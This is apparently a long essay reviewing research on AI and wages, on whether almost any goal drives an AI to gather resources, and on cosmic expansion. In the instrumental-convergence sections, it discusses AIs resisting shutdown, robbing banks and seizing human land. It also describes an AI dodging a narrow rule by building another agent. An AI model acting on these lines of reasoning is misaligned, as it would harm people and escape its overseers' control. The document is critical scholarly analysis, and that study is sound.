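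But a design will never trade for more than five pages, because the AI could draw the design itself in the time it takes to write five pages. If the AI costs $1 an hour to run, five pages are worth five cents, so the person can earn at most five cents an hour. If the AI became ten times faster at both tasks, the person would have the same comparative advantage but could earn at most half a cent an hour. Comparative advantage is consistent with wages too low to buy food, as Barnett (2025) points out in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for Epoch AI.

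The AI and the people it trades with will probably not specialise completely. A growing AI economy needs more and more designs, and a fixed number of people can't supply them all, so the AI has to draw some itself. The price then settles at five pages per design, which is the AI's opportunity cost. The person gets the whole gain from the trade but earns only five cents.

### The cost of computing as a wage ceiling

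In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which a finite amount of computing can do every kind of valuable work, including physical work done through machines, and the supply of computing keeps growing. Some work, such as producing food and energy, is a bottleneck because the economy can't keep growing without more of it. Other work, perhaps including the arts and hospitality, is supplementary because the economy can grow without expanding it. In this model, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people.

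After that, workers contribute only the computing they save. The wage for a job equals the value of what could be produced elsewhere with the computing needed to automate it. Workers in supplementary jobs earn even less than that, because otherwise it would be profitable to automate their jobs.

Suppose one person's work takes 10^15 FLOP per second, the earlier estimate for the brain. Chips that perform 10^13 FLOP per joule, about as many as the best current systems, would use 100 watts. Running them for 24 hours would take 2.4 kilowatt-hours, which costs about 20 cents at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The electricity to match a person's eight-hour workday would cost a third of that, or about 6 cents.

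The chips cost much more than the electricity. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at 16 bits and cost about $30,000 in 2023, or $16 a day if it lasts five years. At the rate of improvement in performance per dollar that Epoch AI measured, chips bought at the end of 2025 would do the same computing for $6 to $7 a day. Physics sets a minimum only for the energy. The price of a chip depends on factories, skills and profits, and it could fall much further if machines built the chips.

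The amount of computing is also very uncertain. Restrepo cites estimates for the brain that range from 10^16 to 10^18 FLOP per second. The table compares today's chips with Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the limit of ordinary chip technology.

| Computing needed to replace one person | Electricity per day, today's chips | Electricity per day, at the limit of ordinary chips |
|---|---|---|
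| 10^15 FLOP per second | 20 cents | 0.04 cents |
| 10^16 FLOP per second | $2 | 0.4 cents |
| 10^18 FLOP per second | $190 | 40 cents |

At the highest estimate, eight hours of electricity costs about $64 today, slightly more than a day's pay at the American federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. Real programs reach only a fraction of a chip's peak speed, which raises every figure in the table. So the cap may still be above many people's wages, but it would fall far if chips kept improving.

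Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of Restrepo's chapter, give a reason to expect a slow transition. They cite an estimate that, for some image-analysis tasks computers can already do, employing people will stay cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halves every year. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that pay will fall towards the cost of computing first in work whose results are easy to measure. Workers whose results are hard to measure can earn more, but only until someone finds a way to measure those results.

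Restrepo also concludes that labour's share of all income falls towards zero. This assumes that computing grows without limit, which the physical ceilings rule out, but the ceilings are so high that labour's share could still become tiny. Eight billion people at 10^15 FLOP per second each add up to about 10^25 FLOP per second. At Landauer's limit, an extra watt per square metre of waste heat would allow AI on Earth to reach 10^34 FLOP per second. If it did, labour's share would be about a billionth.

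The wage cap follows from employers' incentives, not from physical limits. An employer who can get the same work from a machine has a reason not to pay a worker more than the machine costs. The cap therefore assumes that the machine's work is a substitute for the worker's, that the law allows the employer to use it, and that AI companies compete. A company with a monopoly on AI could charge far more than its computing costs, which would raise the cap.

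### When land and energy run short

Restrepo's most reassuring result is that total wages after AGI are at least as high as they were before any automation. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before. If they could earn more there than in the AI economy, that economy would be using its workers inefficiently, which competitive markets are supposed to prevent. Thompson and colleagues object that this compares full automation with none, so moving from today's partial automation to full automation might still lower wages.

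The argument also fails if the zone needs land, energy or minerals, because then its workers have to outbid the AI economy for them. Restrepo acknowledges this. He adds that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce resources would still rise, but that helps only the people who own those resources.

Wages could fall far below the cost of the land needed to feed a worker. A person's food supplies about 100 watts, as much power as the computer in the example uses. A hectare of wheat that yields eight tonnes a year feeds about 30 people, so each person needs about 330 square metres. Solar panels on that area, converting 20% of average sunlight, would deliver about 12 kilowatts, enough for 120 such computers. The electricity would be worth about $23 a day. If land became so scarce that panels competed for every field, renting enough land to feed one person could cost nearly that much,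 while that person's wage might be capped at a few cents. Factories that made food from electricity would need far less land, but they would still use energy that could run computers.

Barnett uses a standard formula for output, Y = A L^a K^b W^c, to derive falling wages. Here A is technology, L is labour (including AI workers), K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land. The exponents add to 1, and the wage is the extra output from one more worker. If labour and capital both grow by a factor s while land stays fixed, the wage is multiplied by s^(−c). With c = 0.1, each doubling of labour and capital cuts wages by about 7%, and a thousandfold increase halves them.

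Better technology can make up for this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, and Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI. But technology can't improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, Barnett expects wages to fall as they did in farming societies, where growing populations shared a fixed amount of land. Wages there stopped falling at subsistence because people starved, but with AI workers they could fall until they only covered the cost of running an AI.

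Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. Physical limits on innovation can't justify the 20-year figure, since Barnett thinks we are still far from them. That figure depends on AI workers multiplying much faster than factories and roads, which is a guess about growth rates. The long-run argument is better, but it also assumes that someone keeps adding AI workers until the wage barely covers their running costs, which doesn't follow from physics.

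*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages as the outcome of a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. If AI can eventually do every task, wages collapse to what an equivalent amount of capital earns. If there are always enough tasks too complex for AI, wages can rise forever. But in a simulation with a fixed resource, such as minerals or energy, that accounts for 10% of output, wages peak after about ten years even though some tasks always remain for people. The fixed resource slows the growth of capital, so automation eventually outpaces it.

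Automating research has the opposite effect in their model, because it speeds up technological progress so much that wages rise again, even after machines can do every job. Korinek and Suh expect fixed resources to slow research eventually, but they did not combine the two effects in one model.

### Jobs that people want people to do

Some customers care who does the work. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society keeps for people, perhaps including those of priests and judges. They find that enough of these jobs would keep wages rising. A government could also hold back automation to protect wages, but in their simulation this eventually leaves output at a small fraction of its potential.

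The economist Alex Imas argues in *What will be scarce?* (2026) that demand for human work will grow as people get richer. In America, the richest fifth of households spend 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth, and the ratio is much larger for things like restaurant meals and entertainment. In an experiment with art prints, being the only copy raised the value of human-made prints by 44%, but of prints made with AI by only 21%. Imas doesn't claim that labour's share of income must rise, and thinks the argument works best for rich countries.

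Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) shows how people with only a mild taste for human work could come to spend most of their money on it. Suppose people's enjoyment is 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L)), where K is the amount of machine-made goods and L is the amount of human performance, such as concerts. Machine-made goods can provide nearly ten units of enjoyment, while performances can never add more than one. With one unit of each, people spend 9% of their money on performances. If machines raise K to 5 while L stays at 1, the share rises to 52%, and at K = 10 it reaches 99%, because people then have so many goods that another one adds almost nothing to their enjoyment.

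Forethought's essay nevertheless concludes that labour's share will probably fall towards zero. Beaches and minerals are scarce too, so the extra spending could go to them instead of to human work. Concerts take time, which people may prefer to spend on better entertainment from machines. AI can also keep inventing new goods, so people may always want more of what machines make. The original Coca-Cola had over half of American soda sales in 1940 and has less than a fifth now, because companies kept inventing other drinks.

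I find these objections persuasive for labour's share, but a small share of a huge economy could still be a good wage.

### Bottlenecks before full automation

Until AI can do everything, people may earn more by doing what it can't. This depends on how easily employers can replace workers with AI, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that more AI lowers labour's share of income when the elasticity is above 1, but lowers wages only above a second, higher threshold. Between the two thresholds, workers earn more but receive a smaller share of total income. Physics doesn't determine this elasticity, and it may differ between jobs.

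Workers who help build AI may also gain. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), labour produces AI, so spending on AI raises the pay of workers whom AI developers need and can't easily replace.

Korinek, Jones and colleagues modelled the years to 2030 for the Anthropic Institute in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026). In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive jobs are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, while wages in other jobs, such as construction, are 34% higher. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. The researchers attach no probability to this scenario, and say that AI's effects on the labour market have so far been fairly muted. Their model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which would threaten the jobs where wages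 rise.

### Who owns the machines

If wages stop supporting people, their incomes will depend on what they own and what others give them. In *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect nearly all income to go eventually to the owners of physical capital, such as chips and robots, because software can spread to all the available hardware, which makes hardware the scarce input. Ownership is already very unequal. On the Gini scale, where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything, the US figure is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in public companies.

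Growiec and colleagues favour giving everyone a stake in capital that they can't sell, or a basic income that is funded by taxes on capital income and grows with it. Countries would probably have to cooperate, because owners can move capital abroad. A tax of 0.1% on an economy a thousand times larger than today's would raise as much as the whole world now earns. A collapse in wages therefore doesn't have to make anyone poor, as Barnett also stresses, provided that people own enough capital or governments can collect the taxes.

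### Trading or taking

All these models assume that everyone respects property. Growiec and colleagues describe what could happen if AI systems controlled their own capital. If the AIs respected human property, two economies could grow side by side, with the human share of the total shrinking toward zero. But the two would compete for energy, land and minerals, and a sufficiently capable AI might ignore human property rights and take everything.

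In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss whether a powerful AI would trade with people for the same reason that humans might, in principle, trade with ants. Because the AI has better things to do with its time, it could gain by paying someone else to do a task. This opportunity cost is a reason to trade with people rather than ignore them, but it doesn't show that trading is better than taking what they have.

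In the earlier example, the AI saves at most three cents an hour by trading with the person, or 24 cents in an eight-hour day. If land were scarce enough, solar panels on the field that feeds the person could supply $23 worth of electricity a day. Taking the field would then be worth about a hundred times as much as the trade, before subtracting the cost of the panels and of overcoming resistance.

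If the person owns the field and others enforce that right, the same scarcity makes the person richer. The AI has to rent or buy the land, and the owner could collect most of the $23 a day and buy food made elsewhere. Whether people starve or can support themselves when land is scarce depends on who owns it and whether others enforce that ownership.

Trade lasts when the stronger side would lose more than it gained by seizing goods, or when it doesn't want to seize them. Courts and police can deter seizure, but only if they can overpower the AI or shut it down. Rival AIs that rely on the same property rules might also defend them. Signal delay would make enforcement slow over interstellar distances. Without effective enforcement, predicting that powerful AI systems will trade with people requires assuming that they value keeping agreements or care about people.

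The same problem could arise even if AI systems do exactly what their owners want. Thompson and colleagues warn that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and that workers might then no longer receive the value of what they produce. In that case, the outcome would depend on the owners' goals and on whether governments can still make them pay taxes.

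## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

A powerful AI would take a farmer's field only if it had a use for what the field could supply. Many writers on AI think almost any goal would give it such a use. Forecasts of what an AI will do that start from physical limits usually rely on this argument, because the limits concern only what it could do.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to gather resources. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a robot that cares only about winning chess games. It can't win if it is unplugged, so it has a reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More space, time, matter and usable energy would help with "almost all goals", including chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use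 money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to rob banks, and nothing in its goal counts against robbery. Omohundro calls such tendencies drives, and expects systems to act on them "unless something explicitly contradicts them".

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that some means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. His list of such means includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. With mature technology, matter and energy can become computers, backups or defences, and a single self-replicating probe could start collecting them from other stars. Bostrom therefore expects a superintelligent AI without rivals to keep spreading until the expansion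 of space stops it. But an AI may have no reason to expand if it has no easy way to use distant matter or if rivals got there first.

### Useful is not the same as worth pursuing

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would help it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects to that inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow isn't trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail. Whether an agent pursues something depends on the time and effort it takes, the risks and the alternatives.

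Gallow argues that anyone who replies that a superintelligent AI could gather resources at little cost is already assuming something about its desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. This is only partly right. If an AI wants only paperclips, the cost of launching a probe is the number of paperclips it could have made with the same energy. Engineers can estimate that number, but not how much an AI might dislike launching probes.

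Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that forecasts of catastrophe need the even stronger claim that an AI would want resources enough to disempower humanity to get them. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no chance of getting caught, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

### A theorem about keeping options open

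The best-known attempt at a proof is *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues. They study agents that move between a finite number of states and collect a reward in each. A simplified version of their main example shows how the theorem works.

Suppose an agent in a corridor can shut down for ever, enter a left-hand room with one place to stay, or enter a right-hand room with two. It can't come back, and it cares only about its average reward in the long run. The four places where it could end up, counting shutdown, carry rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which place has which. Of the 24 ways to assign the rewards, shutting down is best in 6, the left room in 6 and the right room in 12. An agent that always makes the best choice therefore avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases.

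The general proof starts with any assignment of rewards that makes the left room best and swaps the left room's reward with that of one place on the right, which makes the right room best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so the right room must be best at least as often as the left. This works for any list of rewards, and it is what Turner and colleagues mean by saying that "most" reward functions favour keeping options open.

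They define the power of a state s as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest total reward available from s, and E is the average. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent puts on each step compared with the one before. Subtracting R(s), the reward for already being in s, leaves only the reward the agent can still influence. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2. A place in the right-hand room has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

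The theorem covers agents that always choose perfectly in a small world they can see completely. Turner and Tadepalli extended it in 2022 to many kinds of agents that choose imperfectly, and Krakovna and Kramár applied it in 2023 to agents whose goals fit the rewards they received in training. The original theorem is about options, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture the step from there to gathering resources at other agents' expense. They also acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, so the 24 assignments need not be equally likely.

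Thorstad objects to counting states this way. Suppose we replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a closed region of 12 states where the agent does nothing but count sheep. Dreamland then holds 12 of the 15 states where the agent could end up, so by the same reasoning it is the best choice 80% of the time. If the theorem predicts behaviour, we could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland. If instead a sensible agent would see that all 12 states are equivalent, the number of states doesn't tell us what it will choose. I think this objection succeeds, because counting states is informative only if we know which differences between them the agent cares about, and that depends on its goals.

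### If goals were random

Gallow and the philosopher Christian Tarsney both ask what would follow if we knew nothing about an AI's goals and treated them as random. Gallow finds that in a single choice with nothing after it, for any two options, the AI is equally likely to prefer either one. This result alone doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because the reason to gather resources is to use them later.

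When one choice leads to others, Gallow does find some biases. The AI leans towards keeping its present desires and towards acts that leave it more choices later. Gallow doesn't count this as a bias towards resources or power, since having more choices doesn't always go with having more of either. Getting rid of humans, for example, could reduce the AI's options by leaving it fewer agents to deal with. The AI also leans towards acts that leave less to chance, but this bias can be small. In one example with three possible acts, the AI picks them with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

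Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities over outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position widens that range in every direction, any agent that maximises its expected success will prefer it, unless the agent is indifferent between all outcomes. Gaining money, energy or computing power comes close to doing this. But most real choices make some outcomes possible and rule out others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can then predict the choice for every distribution of goals.

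The proof uses two kinds of agent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other nine equally likely. The other lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one should rule that one out, which guarantees success, while the second option would give it an 11 in 12 chance. An agent that is happy with only one outcome should take the second option, which gives it a 1 in 4 chance instead of 1 in 9. Which option offers more power therefore depends on how many outcomes the agent is happy with.

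Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts best when an AI has a good chance of gaining near-total control, since such control makes almost any goal easier to reach. It predicts much less in a world like today's, where even the strongest agents are far from total control and trying to get it is risky. One agent's power also doesn't always reduce another's. Four friends ordering a pizza all have complete power over the toppings if each would go along with whatever the others suggested.

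### Goals that grow with resources

How strongly a goal favors gathering resources depends on how much the AI values each extra unit of what it wants. In the simplest case, the AI values every extra unit equally, whether the units are prime numbers found or happy lives created. It then has a reason to gather more energy whenever doing so would let it produce more of those units overall.

It would also accept very poor odds. Armstrong and Sandberg's fastest probes could reach 4.13 billion galaxies. If this AI had to choose between one galaxy for certain and a one-in-a-billion chance of getting all of them, it would take the chance, because the gamble yields 4.13 galaxies on average.

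Diminishing returns make an agent more cautious, but still leave it a reason to gather resources. If each doubling of its resources is worth the same to an AI, going from one galaxy to 4.13 billion is worth about 32 doublings. The AI would therefore risk losing half of its galaxy only if it had at least a 1 in 33 chance of getting all 4.13 billion. An AI that values every galaxy equally would take the same risk for a chance of about 1 in 8 billion.

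### Goals that can be finished

Other goals can be fully achieved. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky imagined an AI that turned the planet into computers to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Once the AI had a proof, more computing would add nothing to it.

An AI that already expects 99% of the most it could ever get has little reason to risk that by trying to seize power. If failure would leave it with nothing, it should try only if its chance of success is above 99%.

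Bostrom replies that even a satisfied agent would want more resources to be more certain of success. An AI told to make 32 paperclips could recount them, check its counting, and then build better instruments to verify those checks. Each test would add less certainty than the one before, but Bostrom says the AI would continue as long as there was "no relevant cost", and his argument depends on that condition.

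Suppose success is worth 1 to the AI and failure is worth 0. After making the paperclips, it has a 1% chance of having made a mistake. Each unit of resources it uses for checking divides the remaining chance by ten, but also subtracts one millionth from the outcome's value to the AI.

| Units spent on checking | Remaining chance of failure | Gain from the latest unit | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
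| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.000001 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0009 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.00009 | 0.000001 |
| 4 | 1 in a million | 0.000009 | 0.000001 |
| 5 | 1 in 10 million | 0.0000009 | 0.000001 |

The AI stops at four units because it would lose more than it gained by adding a fifth. If the loss from each unit were a trillion times smaller, it would stop at 16.

The result is less comforting if checking reduces the chance of failure more slowly. Suppose the chance of failure is 1% divided by the number of units, so that doubling the resources only halves it. The AI would still stop, at about 100 units at the original cost and about 100 million if units were a trillion times cheaper, but it may have taken a great deal by then.

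Launching one self-replicating probe could bring in a whole galaxy, but the extra resources can help an AI only by reducing its chance of failing at its goal. If that chance is already one in a million, all the resources in the rest of the universe can reduce it by at most one in a million, and the AI shouldn't launch even one probe if doing so adds a greater risk of failure than that.

An AI that cares only about its 32 paperclips loses nothing it values by using up energy or galaxies. Risk can give it a reason not to expand, for instance if each expansion has some chance of provoking people who would melt the paperclips. Designers could also make the AI value using less. Otherwise expanding may have no downside for the AI at all, and then any gain, however tiny, is enough to keep it going.

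Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom's thesis needs an account of what it means to promote a goal. If any action that raises the chance of success at all promotes the goal, then a paperclip-making AI promotes its goal by counting its paperclips for the thousandth time. But a slightly higher chance of success alone is a poor reason to expect an AI to conquer a galaxy.

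### Deadlines and impatience

An AI with a deadline may not be able to use distant resources in time. If it has to finish something on Earth within eight years, nothing around any other star can help, because even light takes 8.4 years to reach the nearest one and return. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, rock from Mercury takes five years to become a working solar collector, so an AI with a four-year deadline would gain nothing by mining Mercury. But computers on Earth are only a fraction of a light-second apart, so an AI with one day left could still have a reason to seize all of them.

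Some agents have no deadline but value the future less than the present. For example, an AI might value each year 1% less than the year before. At half the speed of light, it could reach a star five light years away in ten years, and the delay would cut the star's value by only about a tenth, so the AI would have a reason to spread from star to star. Reaching Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, would take at least 2.5 million years, which would cut the galaxy's value to about 10^-10,900 of what it would be worth today. The AI would fill our galaxy but never set out for Andromeda unless it found stars to stop at along the way.

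Bostrom explains why such an AI would keep expanding within our galaxy, even though the later stars are worth very little to it now. The AI discounts the cost of a later launch by the same factor as the gain, so if a ten-year hop is worth making today, a similar hop will be worth making in a million years. Only extreme impatience would prevent the first hop. If the value the AI placed on future resources halved with each month of delay, the nearest star's value would fall by a factor of about 10^30 during the trip, and the launch would not be worth its energy.

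An AI that cares only about its home planet faces a different kind of limit. Olson showed that colonies too far away to signal home are useless to it.

### Goals about one's own conduct

Some goals concern the agent's own actions. An AI whose only goal is never to tell a lie can succeed by saying nothing, so it needs no resources. If its goal is for the world to contain as few lies as possible, it has a reason to control everyone who might tell one. The two goals look similar, and a designer who meant the first could easily produce the second.

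In practice an AI would probably combine rules about its conduct with goals about the world. Omohundro doubts that rules would hold, because a system given a revulsion against changing its own code could build another agent to run the modified code for it. This workaround gets past a narrow rule, such as "do not edit this file". It fails if the AI objects to getting the result by any route, since building the other agent is one of those routes. So it matters whether training produces the broad objection or only the narrow one.

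Tarsney accepts that rules of this kind weaken the prediction, since an AI might be strongly averse to seeking power. But someone who knows nothing about an AI's goals has no reason to think it is more likely to be averse to power than to want it. Developers know more, because they choose how to train the AI and can try to make it averse to seeking power.

### Systems with no stable goal

All these cases assume that the AI has a settled goal. Omohundro argues that it will acquire one, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles. Rivals can also exploit it, and an agent able to redesign itself would want to remove the flaw. Bostrom replies that an agent may lose little by keeping its inconsistencies if it never meets anyone who exploits them.

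Even a consistent agent may not keep its goals. Gallow finds a bias towards keeping them, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to do so, because an agent that drops a goal is not failing to pursue any goal it still has.

Many AI agents take a new objective from each user. During a task, such an agent may have a reason to get more computing power or money. That reason ends with the task unless something in the system carries over. The agent might gather resources in bursts, but no single goal would drive it to expand to the edge of the reachable universe. Competition among many such agents could still favour the ones that gather most, whatever their goals.

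### How wide the class is

Many kinds of goals favour gathering resources. They include every goal for which more of something is always better, and many goals with a maximum, if gathering has no downside. A mixed goal can favour gathering because of one small part. Suppose an AI cares mainly about finishing the tasks people give it, but also puts a tiny value on each new prime number it finds. Once the tasks are done, it can still gain by finding primes, so it has a use for more computers.

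A single strong objection can have the opposite effect. If the same AI cared more about respecting property than about any number of primes, it would leave the farmer's field alone, though it might still buy land or settle empty space. So a reason to gather resources is not by itself a reason to take them from people.

Even if most possible goals give a reason to gather resources, that doesn't tell us how likely a trained AI is to have one of them. Gallow proves that whenever two choices lead to different results, infinitely many sets of desires favour each choice, so the share of goals that favour one depends on how we weight them. Even if we agreed on a weighting, it would give us the share among possible goals, not among the goals that training produces. These shares could be very different, just as almost all possible strings of letters are gibberish but few books are.

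Thorstad illustrates this point with a man who helps an old woman across the road. He could have robbed, blackmailed or murdered her, and most ways of reassigning his values among these acts would favour a crime. But his decency isn't luck, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Thorstad expects capable AI systems to learn values well enough for the same to hold. As evidence, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused and gave sensible reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model can give the right answer in conversation and still act differently when it has a task to finish.

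Training can also favour resource-seeking. A company that rewards an AI for making money is selecting for it directly. Other goals can survive training because they produce the same behaviour as the intended goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. If several goals fit the training equally well, the number of them that involve resource-seeking matters again.

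Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. No theorem about possible goals can establish the actual probability. Estimating it requires evidence about what training rewards and what trained systems do when they have a chance to take something they weren't given.

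## What competition and the lack of visible aliens say about expansion

Some forecasts of expansion don't depend on what a typical agent wants. If only a few groups want to spread through space and nobody stops them, they will end up holding most of the territory. The argument applies to any civilisation, including alien ones that began billions of years before us, so the lack of visible aliens is evidence about whether it is right.

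### Selection at the frontier

Hanson's *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998) models settlers who move from star to star. Each colony grows for a while and then launches probes at other stars, and some of the probes fail on the way. Hanson assumes that colonies have different values and make their own decisions. He also assumes that nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled star, so the first to arrive gets it.

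Suppose a colony's launching capacity doubles every ten years, so it can send 4 probes after 20 years, 8 after 30 or 16 after 40. Each star is ten light years from the next, the trip takes 20 years, and one probe in eight survives it. Colonies that launch after 20 years die out. Those that launch after 30 years just replace themselves and advance ten light years every 50 years. Those that launch after 40 years double in number each generation but take 60 years to advance the same distance. After 3,000 years, the 30-year colonies are 600 light years from home and the 40-year colonies are 500, so only 30-year colonies have settled beyond 500 light years, even if most colonies would rather wait longer.

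Hanson shows that, in general, a colony at the very front leaves one successor on average, however many probes it launches. If frontier colonies averaged more than one, some could launch a little earlier, giving up some growth for speed, and pull ahead.

Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Few colonists stay behind the front, and those who do are in a hurry to catch up. If capturing a star's light takes too long to be worthwhile, such a wave could have passed us long ago and left a quiet region with plenty of unused starlight. By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, capturing it is fast enough to be worthwhile, since their solar collectors double in area every eight or nine months. Hanson also concedes that slower settlers with other tastes might follow and use what the first wave left.

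The argument assumes that goals vary and coordination is weak, rather than assuming which goals are typical. Hanson (2008) writes that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. A single government or AI that controlled every launcher could prevent the race from starting. After the first launches, signal delay would make the race very hard to stop.

### Two generations or sixty

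The 30-year colonies in the example go through 60 generations in 3,000 years. Armstrong and Sandberg reply to Hanson that a civilisation launching directly at every galaxy needs only two or three generations. With so few, goals have little chance to drift towards speed for its own sake, and the founders can more easily keep control.

Selection can still act in a single generation if rival groups launch from the same home. In *Space races*, Sandberg (2018) finds that the group with the most resources can take everything if it knows its rival's plans, because it can send slightly faster probes to all of the rival's targets. In one of his examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources reaches a target 200 light years away in 240 years, while its rival would need 361 years. But if the rival first spends between about 7 and 40 years settling nearby stars and then uses their resources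 for a faster launch, it arrives first, after 214 years at best.

The number of generations also depends on the engineering. Sandberg finds that a probe launched at half the speed of light gets nearly all the extra range that refuelling can provide by stopping every billion years, which would mean dozens of generations on the longest routes. The forum post *Relativistic Colonization* proposes probes that copy themselves in flight and describes this method as closer to Hanson's picture.

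Sandberg calculates that reaching the highest practical speeds takes a very small part of the reachable resources, so even a hard race need not use up much of the universe. A group that wants art or happy lives can therefore settle galaxies as fast as one that wants only to expand, then use them for its own purposes. This means we can infer little from selection for speed about what the winners will do next. Sandberg adds that fighting, or bad rules set before the colonies lost contact, could still waste a great deal.

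### Five motives for expanding

Armstrong and Sandberg also argue that most civilisations able to expand would include someone with a reason to do so. They give five motives, each with its own premises.

Some subgroups, such as space enthusiasts or certain religious groups, may simply want to settle space. A group controlling a thousandth of a Dyson swarm could power even the most demanding of the proposed launches in about eight months if the replicators weighed 30 grams, but would need 11 million years if they weighed 500 tonnes. Expansion for this reason also requires that a civilisation's members differ and that the majority doesn't interfere. A civilisation run by one AI and its exact copies might have no such subgroups.

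Other subgroups may want to escape a dominant one. Probes that leave fast enough can cross a horizon beyond which no pursuer can ever catch them. This scenario requires a dominant subgroup and a way to launch unnoticed, and those who escape might settle only a tiny part of the universe.

A dominant group may send out police probes to stop anyone else from settling or escaping. It would do this only if it cared what fugitives do in places that can never affect it and found policing billions of galaxies easier than guarding the launchers at home.

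Spreading out also protects a civilisation against disasters such as supernovae and wars. This is a good reason for some expansion, but the benefit of adding colonies shrinks quickly. If each colony had a 1% chance of destruction in some period, and the disasters were independent, the chance of losing all of ten colonies would be 10^-20. A war or a hostile AI could spread from colony to colony, which makes distant colonies more useful, but new colonies can also become enemies.

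A civilisation might take the universe so that nobody else can. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine civilisations that would all be content to leave it empty, but each fears that another will take it first. This motive depends on believing that rivals exist within reach. If civilisations are rare enough, the expansion of space separates them before they can meet.

Expansion requires only one capable group to act on one of these motives. If a lack of desire explains why we see no aliens, then every such group, in every civilisation, must have either stayed at home or met someone able to stop it. Coordination could produce that result within one civilisation, but civilisations that have never been in contact can't coordinate.

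### Whether intelligence lasts

Selection could also work against expansion. Ćirković's *Permanence* examines an idea from a 2002 novel by Karl Schroeder, that intelligence is a trait like any other and evolution keeps it only while it gives an advantage. Humans could live in a swamp with enough equipment, but a war or a breakdown would eventually destroy the equipment, and the crocodiles, which only need to swim and eat, would take over again. In the novel, starfaring species are replaced on world after world by descendants adapted to live without tools.

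Ćirković thinks the scenario in which species lose their technology through natural selection deserves study but has flaws. A species needs its technology only long enough to launch probes, which could be a few decades on Armstrong and Sandberg's estimates. On the frontier Hanson describes, selection would also favor the ability to build probes, and so preserve the technology that it removes in a settled habitat. And machines that copy their designs exactly and correct errors would not evolve as animals do.

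### The Fermi question

The physicist Enrico Fermi asked where all the aliens are. Ćirković cites an estimate that the average Earth-like planet in our galaxy is 6.4 billion years old, nearly two billion years older than the Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg extend the question to other galaxies. Probes launched two billion years ago at half the speed of light could have reached us from about 2.6 million galaxies. That number rises to 388 million for probes launched five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light.

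Astronomers look for such civilisations partly by searching for the waste heat of Dyson swarms, which would make a star brighter than expected in the infrared. A 1997 survey that Hanson cites found that matter at about room temperature absorbed less than 1% of the light from each of 230 nearby Sun-like stars.

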